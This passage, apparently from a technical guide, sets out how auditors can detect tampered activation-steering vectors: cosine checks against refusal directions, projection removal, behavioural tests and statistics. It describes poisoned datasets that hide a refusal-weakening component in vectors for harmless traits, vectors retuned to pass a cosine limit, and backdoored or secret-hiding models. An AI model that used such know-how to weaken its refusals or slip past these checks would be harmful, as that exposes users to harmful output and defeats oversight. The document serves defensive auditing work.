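The prompt format can make the check much more sensitive. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' pairs contained an explicit instruction and no answer, like the instruction formats in Braun's thesis. With those formats, Braun's vectors from ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours, which implies a $T/m^2$ of about 1 or less. Two honest vectors from 20 pairs each should then have a cosine of about 0.95, so 0.88 could stand out. Braun's questions were about an assistant's behaviour and personality, so an auditor would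 have to measure the spread again for a formatting trait.

Larger datasets also make tampering easier to detect. In the earlier calculation, replacing 30% of the pairs with pairs for a roughly opposite behaviour gave a cosine of 0.91 with the clean vector. With 800 pairs, an untampered vector should have a cosine of at least 0.98 with the reference even at high scatter, so 0.91 would be a clear warning. The same value would be much weaker evidence if the reference came from another author and vectors from different honest authors typically had a cosine of only 0.80.

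Rotating a steering vector by the same angle can also have very different effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions at right angles to their steering vectors, and the trait scores hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations, below the common limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They argue that a model's output barely responds to many directions in its activations, so infinitely many vectors can steer it in nearly the same way.

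Their classifiers scored only the trait, so they could have missed a hidden shift. The refusal direction is also far from random, and the harmful lower-case vector steered this same Llama model. How closely a vector resembles its reference therefore doesn't establish whether it is harmful, so an auditor should also compare it with directions whose effects are known, where a cosine of −0.48 is hard to mistake for random variation.

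### When no trusted reference exists

Sometimes a clean reference is missing only because nobody has made one. For a simple trait such as using bullet points, an auditor can make one in an afternoon with a script that adds an instruction to a few hundred ordinary prompts. This is harder when the trait needs expert judgement or the auditor cannot run the model.

An auditor who has only the suspect pairs can still check whether they give a stable vector. The method is to split them into random halves, compute a vector from each and take the cosine $c$ between the two. For an independent dataset as large as the whole one, from the same source, the formula above predicts a cosine of

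$$\frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

*TOPol* (2025) uses a similar split-half test with a threshold of 0.6 to decide which directions found in text data are reproducible. In a steering dataset, a split-half cosine of 0.6 would predict a cosine of 0.75 between vectors computed from full-sized datasets. A much lower split-half cosine would mean that the dataset is too small or too scattered for comparing directions to be informative.

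A stable vector may still come from altered texts, because both halves of the dataset contain any shift that nearly all the pairs share. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of directions in a model of chemical structures, reports that refitting the directions on 100 resamples of the data gave median cosines close to 1 for nearly all properties, but it does not treat this as evidence that the directions were free of unrelated influences.

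Vectors from other publishers can serve as a weaker substitute for a clean reference. If four publishers offer vectors for the same trait, model and layer, and only three agree, the auditor should look more closely at the fourth. The auditor should first check whether the three used the same upstream dataset, since vectors computed from the same altered dataset would also agree. Differences in format or formula could just as easily explain why the fourth differs.

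The auditor can also build vectors for other harmless traits in the same format as the suspect vector. These show what lengths are normal for that model and layer, and how far clean vectors usually point towards or away from refusal, but not which direction the suspect vector should have. If the suspect vector falls well outside these ranges, its trait might still explain the difference, so the auditor has to compare the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. That comparison needs no reference vector.

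## Checking the vector for unwanted components

The cosine between a steering vector and a clean reference measures how far the vector has turned. To find out what it has turned towards, the auditor compares it with directions for behaviours that must not change. Refusal is a natural first choice because its direction is unusually well tested. The check requires only the vector, the model and some trusted prompts, so it works even if the publisher withholds the contrastive pairs.

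### Measuring the refusal component

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, and keep them separate from the prompts for later behavioural tests. Li and colleagues used 128 of each kind to compute the refusal direction and 32 of each to validate it.
2. Run the prompts through the model and compute the refusal direction $r$ at the layer where the steering vector acts.
3. Confirm on the validation prompts that adding $r$ makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it from the activations barely changes the answers to them. Li and colleagues also excluded the last fifth of the layers.
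4. Compute the steering vector's cosine with $r$, and how far the vector moves an activation along $r$ at the recommended strength.
5. Repeat step 4 for a few vectors for other harmless traits, built from trusted pairs in the same format, to see which values are normal.

The movement in step 4 matters because a cosine ignores both the vector's length and the steering strength. A convenient measure is

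$$s = \frac{\alpha\,(v \cdot r)}{\|r\|^2}$$

Since $r$ runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, $s = -1$ moves an activation toward the harmless side by the full distance between the two averages. In the worked example, the suspect vector (4, −3) has a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction (0, 2) at any strength, but $s$ is −0.75 at strength 0.5 and only −0.15 at strength 0.1. There seems to be no published limit for $s$, so the auditor has to compare it with the values for clean vectors.

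Clean vectors are also a better baseline for the cosine than random directions. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction usually has a cosine within 0.03 of zero with any fixed direction. The clean vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built for formatting and language traits had cosines up to 0.10 from zero.

The same procedure works for other protected behaviours, such as honesty or acceptance of correction, with a direction built from trusted contrastive pairs in place of $r$. The auditor should first check that each direction steers its behaviour, because a low cosine with a direction that doesn't is no evidence that the vector leaves the behaviour alone. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built vectors for 67 behaviours in three models, and 15 to 20 of the vectors in each model failed this check.

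### Removing the component

An auditor who finds an unwanted component can subtract it. With $\hat r = r/\|r\|$, projection removal gives

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

For the suspect vector in the worked example, $\hat r = (0, 1)$ and $v \cdot \hat r = -3$, so $v_\perp = (4, -3) + 3\,(0, 1) = (4, 0)$. Its cosine with the refusal direction is zero. In this toy case the result equals the clean reference, because the tampering changed only the component along the refusal direction.

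The subtraction applies to the steering vector, never to the model's activations, where it would stop the model refusing harmful requests.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried projection removal on all their altered vectors. On average, it closed 82% of the gap in the rate of harmful compliance between the altered and clean vectors. For example, if the rate were 4% with the clean vector and 54% with the altered one, closing 82% of the gap would lower it to 13%. In three of the eight combinations of model and trait, the rate fell to the clean vector's level or below.

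Some repairs were much weaker than average. In the worst combination, the repair reduced harmful compliance by only 9 percentage points. Every altered vector had raised it by at least 19 points, so about half or more of the increase remained in that case.

Removal did little damage to the declared trait. The share of harmless answers showing the trait changed by at most 9 points in any combination, and hardly at all on average. On clean vectors, removal changed harmful compliance by at most 5 points and the trait by at most 2, excluding the lower-case vector in Gemma, which never worked properly. Removal is therefore a low-risk precaution for any vector whose declared trait is unrelated to refusal.

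Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they applied the same formula to ordinary, untampered vectors. They measured the average size of the change in harmful compliance, in either direction, before and after removal. Across their six models, removal shrank this change by 11 to 25% on average. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a jailbreak that told the model how to begin its answer, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

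The most likely reason for the difference is that the harm in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' work came from edits aimed at the same direction they later removed, whereas Li and colleagues' vectors were aimed only at their intended traits. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers can rebuild a refusal component after it has been removed from the steering vector.

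Removing the measured refusal direction $\hat r$ from the steering vector also leaves part of the true refusal component behind if $\hat r$ is inaccurate. If $\hat r$ has a cosine of $c$ with the direction that really controls refusal, and the error is unrelated to the steering vector, a share $1 - c^2$ of the true component remains. This share is 19% for a cosine of 0.9 and 36% for 0.8.

Removing several directions one after another can undo the earlier removals. Suppose the auditor also wants to protect a behaviour with direction (0.6, 0.8). After the first removal, the vector (4, 0) has a component of 2.4 along this direction, and subtracting it gives (2.56, −1.92), which points against refusal again. The solution is to make the directions perpendicular to one another before subtracting, which removes everything in the space they span. This would leave nothing in two dimensions, but a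 vector with thousands of coordinates has many other directions left. Even so, each extra direction removed can take away some of the declared trait.

### A limit on the cosine

A hosting site could also reject any vector whose cosine with the refusal direction falls below a fixed limit. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested whether such a limit still protects the model when someone retunes the altered data to meet it. They used the lower-case trait in Llama, where the altered vector had done the most harm, and ran three trials at each of five limits.

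With the retuned vector and a cosine limit of −0.10, the model carried out 5.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% for the altered vector without a limit. The retuned vector passed the check and still did its declared job, producing lower case in 87% of harmless answers, but it was nearly harmless. At the loosest limit, −0.30, the cosine reached only −0.21 and the model carried out 8.3% of harmful requests.

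This result is encouraging, but it covers only one trait in one model. The results for the other combinations suggest that a limit of −0.30 would be too loose. In one combination, the altered vectors had an average cosine of −0.22, yet harmful compliance rose by at least 19 points in all eight combinations. A limit of −0.10 would have separated the clean vectors from the altered vectors' average in every combination. Other models, layers and prompt formats need their own limits, which the auditor can set from clean vectors.

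### Why published results disagree

Studies disagree about whether a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts its effects. Li and colleagues found that it predicts the effect on safety very well, but Ong and colleagues found that it doesn't predict the effect on refusal at all, and argue that a low cosine is no evidence of safety. The findings differ even though both studies included the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

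Li and colleagues summarised each steering vector by how fast the harmful compliance rate $C$ rose with steering strength, and fitted a line for each model:

$$\frac{C(1.5) - C(-1.5)}{3} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, r) + \varepsilon$$

Without a jailbreak, the cosine explained 61 to 92% of the variance across the six models. With the jailbreak that dictated the start of the answer, it explained 85 to 91% in five of them but only 2% in the smallest, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. That exception depends on the prompts, because the cosine explained 66% in the same model without a jailbreak and 88% with one that forbade apologies and disclaimers.

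The size of the effect varied far more across prompts than the correlation did. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with harmful compliance 19 points higher per unit of strength under the first jailbreak, but only 3 points higher without a jailbreak.

Each line is based on only nine vectors, so the percentages are imprecise. For a correlation of −0.93 from nine points, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.99, which corresponds to 48 to 97% of the variance.

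Ong and colleagues tested whether the cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors predicts how much steering one behaviour changes the other, for every pair of behaviours. On behaviours held out of the fit, ordinary cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. They also tried several variants and picked the best one for each model after seeing the results, which explained at most 23%.

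One reason is that the cosine between two vectors is symmetric, while side effects depend on which behaviour is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

This argument is weak against a check on refusal alone, where only the effect on refusal matters. If that check worked, the correlation between each vector's cosine with refusal and its measured effect on refusal would be clearly positive. Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with 95% intervals that reached no higher than 0.19.

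| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 9 per model, from multiple-choice pairs that differ in the answer letter | 47 to 52 per model, from about 50 pairs of prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless prompts, chosen for its control over refusal | Apparently the steering vector for strict refusal, built like the others |
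| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks | 96 prompts, of which 16 are borderline requests and the rest ordinary tasks |
| Strength | −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector's own length | A separate range for each vector, kept low enough for fluent text |
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests carried out | Average strictness of refusal on a four-point scale, rated by a language model |

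These differences could account for much of the conflict. A model is unlikely to refuse a prompt such as "Book me a flight", with or without steering, so averaging over all 96 prompts dilutes any effect on refusal. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not test robustness to jailbreaks, which is where Li and colleagues saw the largest effects. The two refusal directions may also capture different things, since one separates kinds of request and the other ways of answering. Nobody seems to have tested Ong and colleagues' larger set of vectors on Li and colleagues' harmful requests, which would show how much of the disagreement remains when the requests are the same.

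### What a cosine can decide

As a compromise, an auditor could reject a vector because its cosine is strongly negative, but never approve one because its cosine is near zero. The evidence for the rule against approval is strong and doesn't depend on Ong and colleagues. After projection removal, every vector in Li and colleagues' experiment had a cosine of exactly zero with the measured refusal direction, but the average change in harmful compliance was still at least three quarters of its original size, which an auditor who checked only the cosine would have missed.

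The case for rejection is less certain. Li and colleagues' correlations and the eight altered combinations support it, but the altered vectors came from edits designed to oppose refusal, so they provide little evidence of how often a negative cosine is a false alarm. Ong and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms may be common on ordinary prompts. A vector can also oppose refusal for a legitimate reason, such as a stated purpose of reducing refusals of harmless requests.

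Rejection is still the sensible default when a vector for an unrelated trait falls well below the clean range. A mistaken rejection usually does little harm, since the publisher can supply a new vector or the auditor can build one from trusted pairs. The auditor should record the reason as an unexplained refusal component, not as proof of tampering. If replacing the vector would take a lot of work, the auditor can test it on harmful requests before deciding.

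A strongly positive cosine with the refusal direction is also worth investigating. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Qwen models, a vector that pointed towards refusal sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

### Forecasting side effects from the unsteered model

Ong and colleagues propose replacing the cosine with a forecast that accounts for what happens between layers. The forecast has two parts, which they trained on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

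The first part is a set of probes. A probe $p_j$ is a direction at a later layer that predicts, from the activations, how strongly an answer shows behaviour $j$. The second is a linear map $W$, which predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the layer where steering happens, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat e_j = (W v) \cdot p_j$$

A positive value predicts that steering will strengthen the behaviour, and a negative value that it will weaken it.

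The forecast can differ from the cosine at the steering layer. For example, the repaired vector (4, 0) is at a right angle to the refusal direction. If the map turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.4) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, the vector reaches the later layer as (4, −1.6). With a refusal probe of (0, 1), the forecast is −1.6, so refusal should weaken even though the cosine was zero.

Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the forecaster got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58% of cases. Ordinary cosine similarity did nearly as well as the forecaster, with 66%, 75% and 67% on the effects it ranked highest. On matched cases, the forecaster was more accurate by 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

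It ranked side effects better than ordinary cosine similarity in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically reliable in five. Unlike cosine similarity, it also covers behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

The forecaster is poor at finding the largest effects, which matter most. When it flagged a tenth of the cases, it caught only 18 to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it gave the right sign for at least 90% of those. When it flagged half, it caught 62 to 69%. Some behaviours react to almost any steering, and listing them found the largest effects more often than the forecaster did. An auditor who has measured other vectors on the same model should test those behaviours every time and use the forecast to guess which way they will move.

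No one has shown that the method detects tampering. Ong and colleagues designed it to catch side effects that developers cause by accident, and they tested it only on untampered vectors. Most of its error came from the probes, which are trained on ordinary text and may be inaccurate on the unusual activations that steering produces.

### Reading a vector with a sparse autoencoder

The checks so far need a list of behaviours to test. An auditor could instead try to read the vector's content directly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, so the auditor might hope to pass a steering vector through the network and get a list of the features that make it up.

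In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed that interpreting a steering vector by decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder is misleading. They decomposed a corrigibility vector in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same, and the strongest had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

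A steering vector is much shorter than the activations the autoencoder was trained on, so the autoencoder's bias terms outweigh it. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because the bias terms are there to cancel components that activations contain whatever the text, and subtracting one activation from another has already removed those components.

A second fault matters more for tampering. The autoencoder allows only positive amounts of each feature, but a steering vector can also contain negative amounts, as it does when a component suppresses refusal. Of the features active on the corrigibility pairs, 51% were more active on the texts without the trait, and the decomposition tends to drop such features or wrongly show them as positive amounts of other features.

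Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the texts with and without the trait separately, then subtracting the results. This applies the autoencoder only to normal activations and allows negative amounts, but it requires the contrastive pairs. Because they left the method for future work, an auditor should treat its output as suspicions to test.

### Describing a vector in words

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions about activations, activation differences and sparse autoencoder features. In the version described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the software rescales each activation so that the oracle receives only its direction. The oracle therefore cannot reveal that somebody has doubled a vector's length.

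Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, don't need questions. One model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction (*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*). Anyone can check this text by running it through the original model and measuring the activations.

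One test of these methods used steering vectors for 334 concepts in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each built from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. Another language model was given eight outputs per vector and picked the concept from ten candidates. It picked correctly for 95.8% of the vectors with the activating texts, 92.8% with natural language autoencoders, and 61.4% with the real texts from a 10-million-token collection that most activated the vector. On 119 vectors for personality and behaviour, which came from a different training method, the two newer methods scored 84% and 86%.

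These results are impressive for confirming a declared trait. A vector labelled "bullet points" that produced readings about flattery would be immediately suspect. But the test included no vector with a hidden second component, and there are good reasons to expect that the readings would not reveal one.

The harmful lower-case vector for Llama may still have pointed mostly in the same direction as the clean vector, in which case a method that searches for the best-matching text would tend to produce text about lower case. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that their training rewards only the closest match and does not encourage variety.

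Verbal descriptions of a vector also tend to miss what was subtracted, such as refusal in a vector meant to reduce it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in a word analogy, adding those for two words and subtracting those for a third. At the most informative position, descriptions of the result named the analogy's answer 80 to 87% of the time and often mentioned the added words, but almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

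An auditor can partly compensate by reading the vector with its sign reversed, so that a component that reduces refusal becomes one that increases it. An auditor who has a clean reference vector can do better by subtracting the projection onto the reference and reading the remainder. In the worked example, the remainder is (0, −3), and its reversal, (0, 3), points along the refusal direction. There seem to be no published tests of this on tampered steering vectors.

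Some evidence suggests that readings can expose concealed content when it is the vector's main component. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared models trained to hide a secret word with the original models. Descriptions of the differences in activations revealed the word for most of the altered models. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used very small weight changes to plant short lists of words that a model would produce after a trigger. The planted words were named in 85% of the texts for the relevant direction when the trigger was an ordinary topic, such as Norway or dogs, but in only 21% when it was a three-digit code.

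Some kinds of content are harder to read from a vector than others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' method failed to activate about 11% of sparse autoencoder features in eight attempts. It missed 29% of the features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. Many shared steering vectors control formatting, and a blank or vague reading of such a vector is weak evidence for or against tampering.

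An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder that started out making implausible claims eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one (0.68 versus 0.70). However, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that descriptions can carry real information. For almost every phrasing of the question, a model judged facts such as a blogger's age group or a book's period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself.

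A description is therefore worth testing independently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for descriptions suggesting that a model knew it was being tested. Steering the model towards or away from that awareness, and making the prompts more realistic, changed the measured awareness as expected. If a description suggests weaker refusal, the auditor can likewise compute the vector's refusal component and test how the model responds to harmful requests.

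### Directions missing from the list

Cosines, projection removal and forecasts can only detect shifts in behaviours that someone chose to list. Even a long list can cover little of the vector space. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, directions for 67 behaviours span at most 67 dimensions, which contain on average only 1.6% of a random direction's squared length. Verbal readings need no list, but they tend to show whatever dominates the vector.

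The auditor can at least measure how much of the vector the list leaves unexplained. They subtract the vector's projection onto the space spanned by the clean reference and all the tested directions, then divide the length of the remainder by the vector's original length. Random error alone can make this ratio large when the vector comes from a few widely scattered pairs, so a large ratio isn't suspicious in itself. It is informative if clean vectors with the same format and number of pairs have a much smaller ratio, because the suspect vector then contains something consistent that no direction on the list accounts for.

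## Testing the steered model's behaviour

By running the steered model, an auditor can see what a vector does without guessing which direction is responsible. The auditor gives the same prompts to the model without steering, with the clean reference vector, and with the suspect vector.

Comparing the model's behaviour with the suspect vector to its behaviour without steering shows whether the vector is safe to use. Untampered vectors also have side effects, some of them large, so evidence of tampering comes from comparing the suspect vector with the clean reference.

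### Running the comparison

1. Copy the planned deployment: the same model version, system prompt, chat template, layer, token positions and steering strength.
2. Choose the prompts, the measurements and the limits for passing before reading any answers. Leave out prompts that appear in the contrastive pairs or that helped to compute the refusal direction.
3. Generate complete answers from all three versions with the same sampling settings.
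4. Repeat the run at nearby strengths, such as half, one and a half times and twice the planned one.
5. Mix the answers, remove anything that shows which version wrote them, and score them.

The extra strengths matter because someone may later use the vector at a higher strength. *Steering Awareness* (2025) tested a vector built to weaken refusal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model carried out 1% of 100 harmful requests without steering, 2% at a strength of 4, 4% at 8, 13% at 16 and 19% at 32. An auditor who tried only a strength of 4 would have seen the model carry out just one more harmful request than it did without steering.

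A steered model can pass a safety test because the steering is so strong that its text breaks down. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered models with the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model. Coherent harmful answers became more common as the strength rose, then less common at the highest strengths, where the text broke down. Li and colleagues had their judge label incomprehensible answers separately, which is useful because testers can then work out the harmful share of the readable answers. If 10% of all answers are harmful and 40% are gibberish, a sixth of the readable answers are harmful.

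When a vector and its clean reference differ in length, the longer one changes the model's activations more at the same strength, so the comparison needs another run with the reference's strength adjusted to compensate. Length may explain part of the harm from Aidakhmetov and colleagues' altered bold-text vector for Llama, which was 1.78 times as long as the clean one. Running the clean vector again at 1.78 times the strength would have separated the effect of length from that of direction.

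### What to test

| Test | Prompts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Declared trait | Ordinary requests | Share of answers that show the trait |
| Harmful requests | A public benchmark, as written and again with simple jailbreaks | Harmful compliance rate |
| Borderline requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and requests with both good and bad uses | Share that the model refuses |
| General ability | Reasoning and factual questions with known answers | Accuracy |
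| Intended use | Realistic tasks from the planned application | Whatever would do damage there, such as biased product advice |

The declared trait needs testing, but finding it is little evidence of safety. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' altered vectors kept their declared traits while harmful compliance rose. When they added the altered lower-case vector at every generation step, Llama wrote 90% of its harmless answers in lower case, compared with 62% with the clean vector.

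Tests on borderline requests can mislead in a similar way. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of their self-awareness vector, Qwen models complied with harmful requests more often, but they also refused fewer harmless ones. The vector would look like an improvement if the auditor measured only refusals of harmless requests, so the auditor should investigate a fall in refusals as well as a rise.

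To test general ability and a wider set of behaviours, an auditor can use parts of the benchmark in *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), later renamed SteeringSafety. Some of its 17 datasets cover harmful answers, social bias and hallucination, the behaviours its users steer. The rest measure side effects on ten other behaviours, including expert reasoning (448 questions), factual misconceptions (791), commonsense morality (750), and sycophancy and brand bias (110 each). The brand-bias prompts are worth running on any assistant that recommends products, because the steering file described earlier promoted a chosen brand.

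Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on two models and found that side effects depended on the combination of method, model and steered behaviour, so a good result on one model doesn't carry over to another. Their benchmark measures changes from the unsteered model, so an auditor has to add the clean reference. Its harmful-request dataset leaves out hate speech and stereotyping, which its bias datasets cover, so running only part of the benchmark leaves some behaviours untested.

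### Side effects of honest vectors

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two vectors of a kind that ordinary developers want. One made models more willing to help and came from 100 harmless instructions, each with a refusing and a complying answer. The other made models answer in JSON, a structured data format, and came from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. The researchers then sent 400 harmful requests to each model.

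Both vectors had their intended effect, but harmful compliance also rose. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero and raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%.

The first result is not very surprising, since that vector was meant to reduce refusals. The JSON result matters more for an audit. Someone who downloaded a JSON vector and saw compliance with harmful requests rise from zero to 11.5% might well suspect tampering. They would find out they were wrong only if they tested a clean JSON vector and saw a similar rise.

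The gap widened when Xiong and colleagues used a jailbreaking program that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. Against Llama 2, the program succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

They also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, which usually determine whether a chat model refuses or helps. Scoring only the opening words would still be a mistake, because *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes steered answers that open with a disclaimer and then supply the harmful content.

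Steering has side effects on many behaviours besides refusal. Ong and colleagues measured them with a cross-effect matrix, which has one row for each behaviour they steered and one column for each behaviour they scored. They ran every vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, generating four answers per prompt at each strength. Another model then scored every answer for 67 behaviours. Each entry in the matrix is the average change in a behaviour's score as the steering strength rises.

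Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering the smaller Gemma model to explain its policies more clearly also made it offer more unrequested suggestions, and this effect, the largest in that model, exceeded one point.

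Given these figures, a list of behaviours that differ from the unsteered model provides almost no evidence of tampering, because any working vector would probably produce such a list.

Many of the effects are also correlated. A single dimension, running from short answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. If the suspect vector makes answers longer than the clean reference does, the scores for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching will probably all rise, and the auditor should treat these increases as one finding.

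The full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, but an auditor needs only one row for each vector, or 1,920 answers. With only 3,840 answers, an auditor could compare the suspect vector with the clean reference and check behaviours that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Random directions

Even a random vector can weaken refusal. When Korznikov and colleagues added random vectors to several models' activations, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random vectors and 100 harmful requests, compliance averaged 17% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 10% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

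Ong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their control test, random directions changed the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

Most of the conflict probably comes from the difference in steering strength. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the model's average activation. Ong and colleagues kept their steering weak enough for the text to stay fluent, so their vectors for the smaller Gemma model were only 0.8% to 6% as long as the average activation. Two judges scored their control, which suggests they ran it on that model. If so, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, the control's vectors would have been less than half as long as the average activation.

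The prompts and measurements also differed. Korznikov and colleagues sent requests that the model normally refuses and counted how often it complied, a rate that starts at zero and can only rise. Ong and colleagues averaged scores over ordinary and borderline prompts, so a rise on one prompt could cancel a fall on another. Their control also covered only six entries of the matrix with one sampling seed, so it gives little evidence that even weak random directions are harmless.

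An auditor can use random directions as a fourth condition. If 19 random vectors of the same length as the suspect vector all produce less harmful compliance, the suspect would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest if it were also random. If the random vectors produce about as much harmful compliance as the suspect, the steering is too strong, and the suspect's direction may have little to do with the effect.

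### How many prompts

Suppose the model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. If the true compliance rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent requests would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 requests, that is about 3%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 300 requests.

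Comparing two vectors usually takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each version of the model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts. For 4% and 9%, this is $7.85 \times 0.120 / 0.0025$, or about 380.

| Harmful compliance, clean reference and suspect | Prompts per version |
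|---|---|
| 4% and 23% | about 50 |
| 4% and 9% | about 380 |
| 4.3% and 5.7% | about 3,800 |

Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, which were enough to detect their altered vectors because each raised compliance by at least 19 points. But 100 requests are far too few to distinguish the clean lower-case vector, with 4.3% compliance, from the version retuned to pass a cosine limit, with 5.7%.

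Small tests often provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues tried two further jailbreak programs on 50 requests. With the JSON vector, one program's success rate rose from 10% to 14%, or from five requests to seven. Chance alone could easily explain that increase. Their results on 400 requests are much better evidence.

Because all versions receive the same prompts, the auditor can get more out of each one by counting only the prompts on which two versions disagree. Suppose that, of 400 harmful requests, the model carries out 16 with the clean reference and 36 with the suspect, and that 12 requests appear in both groups. The suspect then fails alone on 24 requests and the clean reference alone on 4. McNemar's test divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum:

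$$\frac{(24 - 4)^2}{24 + 4} \approx 14.3$$

Its square root is about 3.8 standard errors. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give only 2.9.

Sampling more answers to the same prompts does not replace testing more prompts. Ten answers to each of 40 requests still cover only 40 requests, and a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

### Testing many behaviours at once

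Testing 67 behaviours at the usual 5% significance level would produce three or four false alarms on average, even if the two vectors had identical effects. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rare but requires more data. Telling a rate of 4% from one of 9%, for example, then takes about 850 prompts instead of 380.

Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

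$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

then flags the first $k$ behaviours. With $q = 0.05$, on average at most about 5% of flagged results should be false alarms. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.021, 0.09 and 0.40. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so this method flags the first three behaviours, whereas Bonferroni's limit of 0.01 would flag only the first.

Harmful compliance is best tested separately from the other behaviours. An auditor who names it in advance as the main test can use a 5% significance level for it and apply the correction for multiple comparisons only to the others. Anything flagged in the wider search is worth retesting on new prompts.

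These corrections guard against false alarms, but missing a real shift is usually the worse error in a safety audit. A non-significant difference is not enough reason to approve a vector, because the test may have used too few prompts to detect a shift. The auditor should set a tolerance for the difference and approve the vector only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the model carries out 16 of 400 harmful requests with the clean reference vector and 18 of 400 with the suspect one, the difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2.3 to 3.3. The suspect vector would pass with a tolerance of 5 points and fail with one of 3.

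### Checking the judge

A language model usually scores the answers, since reading thousands of them by hand takes too long. Adding a second judge from another model family is an easy way to check the first. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used three judges to decide whether answers were harmful, which is a fairly clear question. The judges reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

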